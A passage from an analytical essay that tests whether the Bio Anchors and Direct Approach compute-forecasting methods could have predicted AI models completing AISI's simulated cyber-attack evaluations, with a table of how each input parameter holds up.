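The network in the second row is almost exactly the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI had just released when Cotra wrote her report. A forecaster in 2020 could have chosen that size, but the formula would then have required 1.7×10^12 examples of 20 hours each, or about four billion years of experience. Nobody trained Mythos Preview that way, and both inputs are wrong in ways that cancel out.

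Cotra's biological evidence would not have led anyone to choose a network with 1.8×10^11 parameters. In her scheme, such a network does about 6×10^12 FLOP per subjective second, roughly six times as much as a mouse brain, and no animal with a brain that size can break into computers. Someone who followed her method strictly would have chosen the brain-sized network and overestimated the compute, even with 32-second examples, unless algorithms had improved nearly eightfold a year.

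The Direct Approach gave the right answer only if k was between about 1,600 and 7,000 tokens, given a slowdown of 50 and threefold progress. The length of one step of the attack is within that range. A decent argument for using it is that a model can correct its mistakes, so perhaps it needs to work like an expert only long enough to complete each step.

The argument is much easier to make after seeing the result. If AISI had divided the same attack into 16 longer steps, k would have doubled and the estimate would have risen 50- to 90-fold, even though the model's task would have been identical. A slowdown of 10, which is closer to Liu's rough measurement, would have raised the estimate 8,000- to 36,000-fold. Barnett and Besiroglu give no rule that favours a step over a plan or a full record, and they admit that for many tasks a forecaster may have only intuition to guide the choice of k.

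Other forecasters had better evidence by late 2025, but it came from testing models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

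AISI also wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its next test, a harder simulated network called Zero Energy. The network took five months to build and has stronger security and no deliberately planted route for the attacker. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, and the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, Engadget reports. GPT-6 Astra also solved it in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

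These errors of months correspond to small errors in compute. Suppose a forecaster in late 2025 thought that task lengths had to grow 16-fold before models could finish some attack. That growth would take 32 months at AISI's first rate and 19 at its second. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the 13-month difference changes the compute estimate by a factor of about five. By comparison, switching from the brain-sized network to the small one in Cotra's formula changes the estimate by a factor of a billion.

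AISI's trend gives a date, though, and converting that date into FLOP requires knowing how much compute developers will be using by then. The method also wouldn't have worked in 2020, when there were no scores of this kind to extrapolate. Anyone who wanted an estimate then had only the models' inputs, and couldn't tell from them which combination would turn out to be right.

### What happens to each parameter

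The inputs that describe how engineers build and train networks mostly still apply when the target changes, but those that describe how hard the task is have wider ranges or stop making sense. The table shows how much estimated training compute differs, in orders of magnitude (OOM), between reasonable input choices for AISI's attack.

| Parameter | Model | What happens | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
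| Brain's FLOP/s | Bio Anchors | Keeps its meaning | It is a physical quantity, and it is enough for anything a person can do at a computer |
| FLOP per parameter | Bio Anchors | Keeps its meaning | It depends on how engineers build networks |
| Data rule (1,700 and 0.8) | Bio Anchors | Keeps its meaning | It links data to network size for any task, though the Chinchilla results revised the numbers |
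| Length of one example | Bio Anchors | Keeps its meaning | The attack takes 20 hours, so the plausible range narrows from 9 OOM to about 5 unless the model has to learn how to learn |
| Judge's confidence (90%) | Direct Approach | Keeps its meaning | The forecaster sets it by convention |
| 6 FLOP per parameter per token | Direct Approach | Keeps its meaning | It is the arithmetic of training |
| Chip prices and spending | Both | Keeps its meaning | They affect the date a training run becomes affordable, and the FLOP estimate doesn't use them |
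| Network's FLOP per subjective second | Bio Anchors | More uncertain, by up to 9 OOM | No animal has the skill, so nothing fixes the size between a brain and a fraction of a mouse |
| Rate of algorithmic progress | Both | More uncertain, by about 2 OOM over six years | The general rates range from threefold to sixfold or more, and cyber skills may have a different rate |
| Domain transfer multiplier | Direct Approach | More uncertain, by an amount included in the row above | Epoch AI polled its staff for a value for transformative AI (median about 0.66), and a cyber value would be another guess |
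| Limit on algorithmic progress | Both | More uncertain, by about 1 OOM | Six years of threefold progress has already passed Cotra's limit of 2 OOM for short examples |
| Scaling-law constants | Direct Approach | More uncertain, by at least 1 to 3 OOM | The two published fits differ by this much, and both describe web text, not attacks |
| Entropy of the text | Direct Approach | More uncertain, without limit for k above about 3,000 | If the true entropy is 0.03 lower than the fitted value, no amount of compute reaches a longer k |
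| Required k | Direct Approach | More uncertain, by 13 to 15 OOM | A forecaster can defend a plan, a step or the whole record |
| Lifetime compute and its thousandfold adjustment | Bio Anchors | Loses its meaning | It gives nearly the same answer for every adult skill |
| Genome size | Bio Anchors | Loses its meaning | No part of the genome corresponds to computer intrusion |
| Evolution's compute | Bio Anchors | Loses its meaning | Natural selection never worked on the skill |
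| Weights on the six hypotheses | Bio Anchors | Loses its meaning | They reflect whether AI has to learn as efficiently as a person |
| 10% reserve for "more than any of these" | Bio Anchors | Loses its meaning | Models have already finished the attack |
| Cut below 10^27 FLOP | Bio Anchors | Loses its meaning | It assumes that companies would have paid for the ability and that everyone would have noticed it |
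| Slowdown factor | Direct Approach | Loses its meaning | AISI counts completed steps, so nobody has to judge whether the work looks human |
| Adjustment towards 10^25 FLOP | Direct Approach | Loses its meaning | Epoch AI chose its size by judgement for transformative AI |
| Arrival exponent (0.3) | Direct Approach | Loses its meaning | It updates on the absence of an event that everyone would notice, and test scores replace it |
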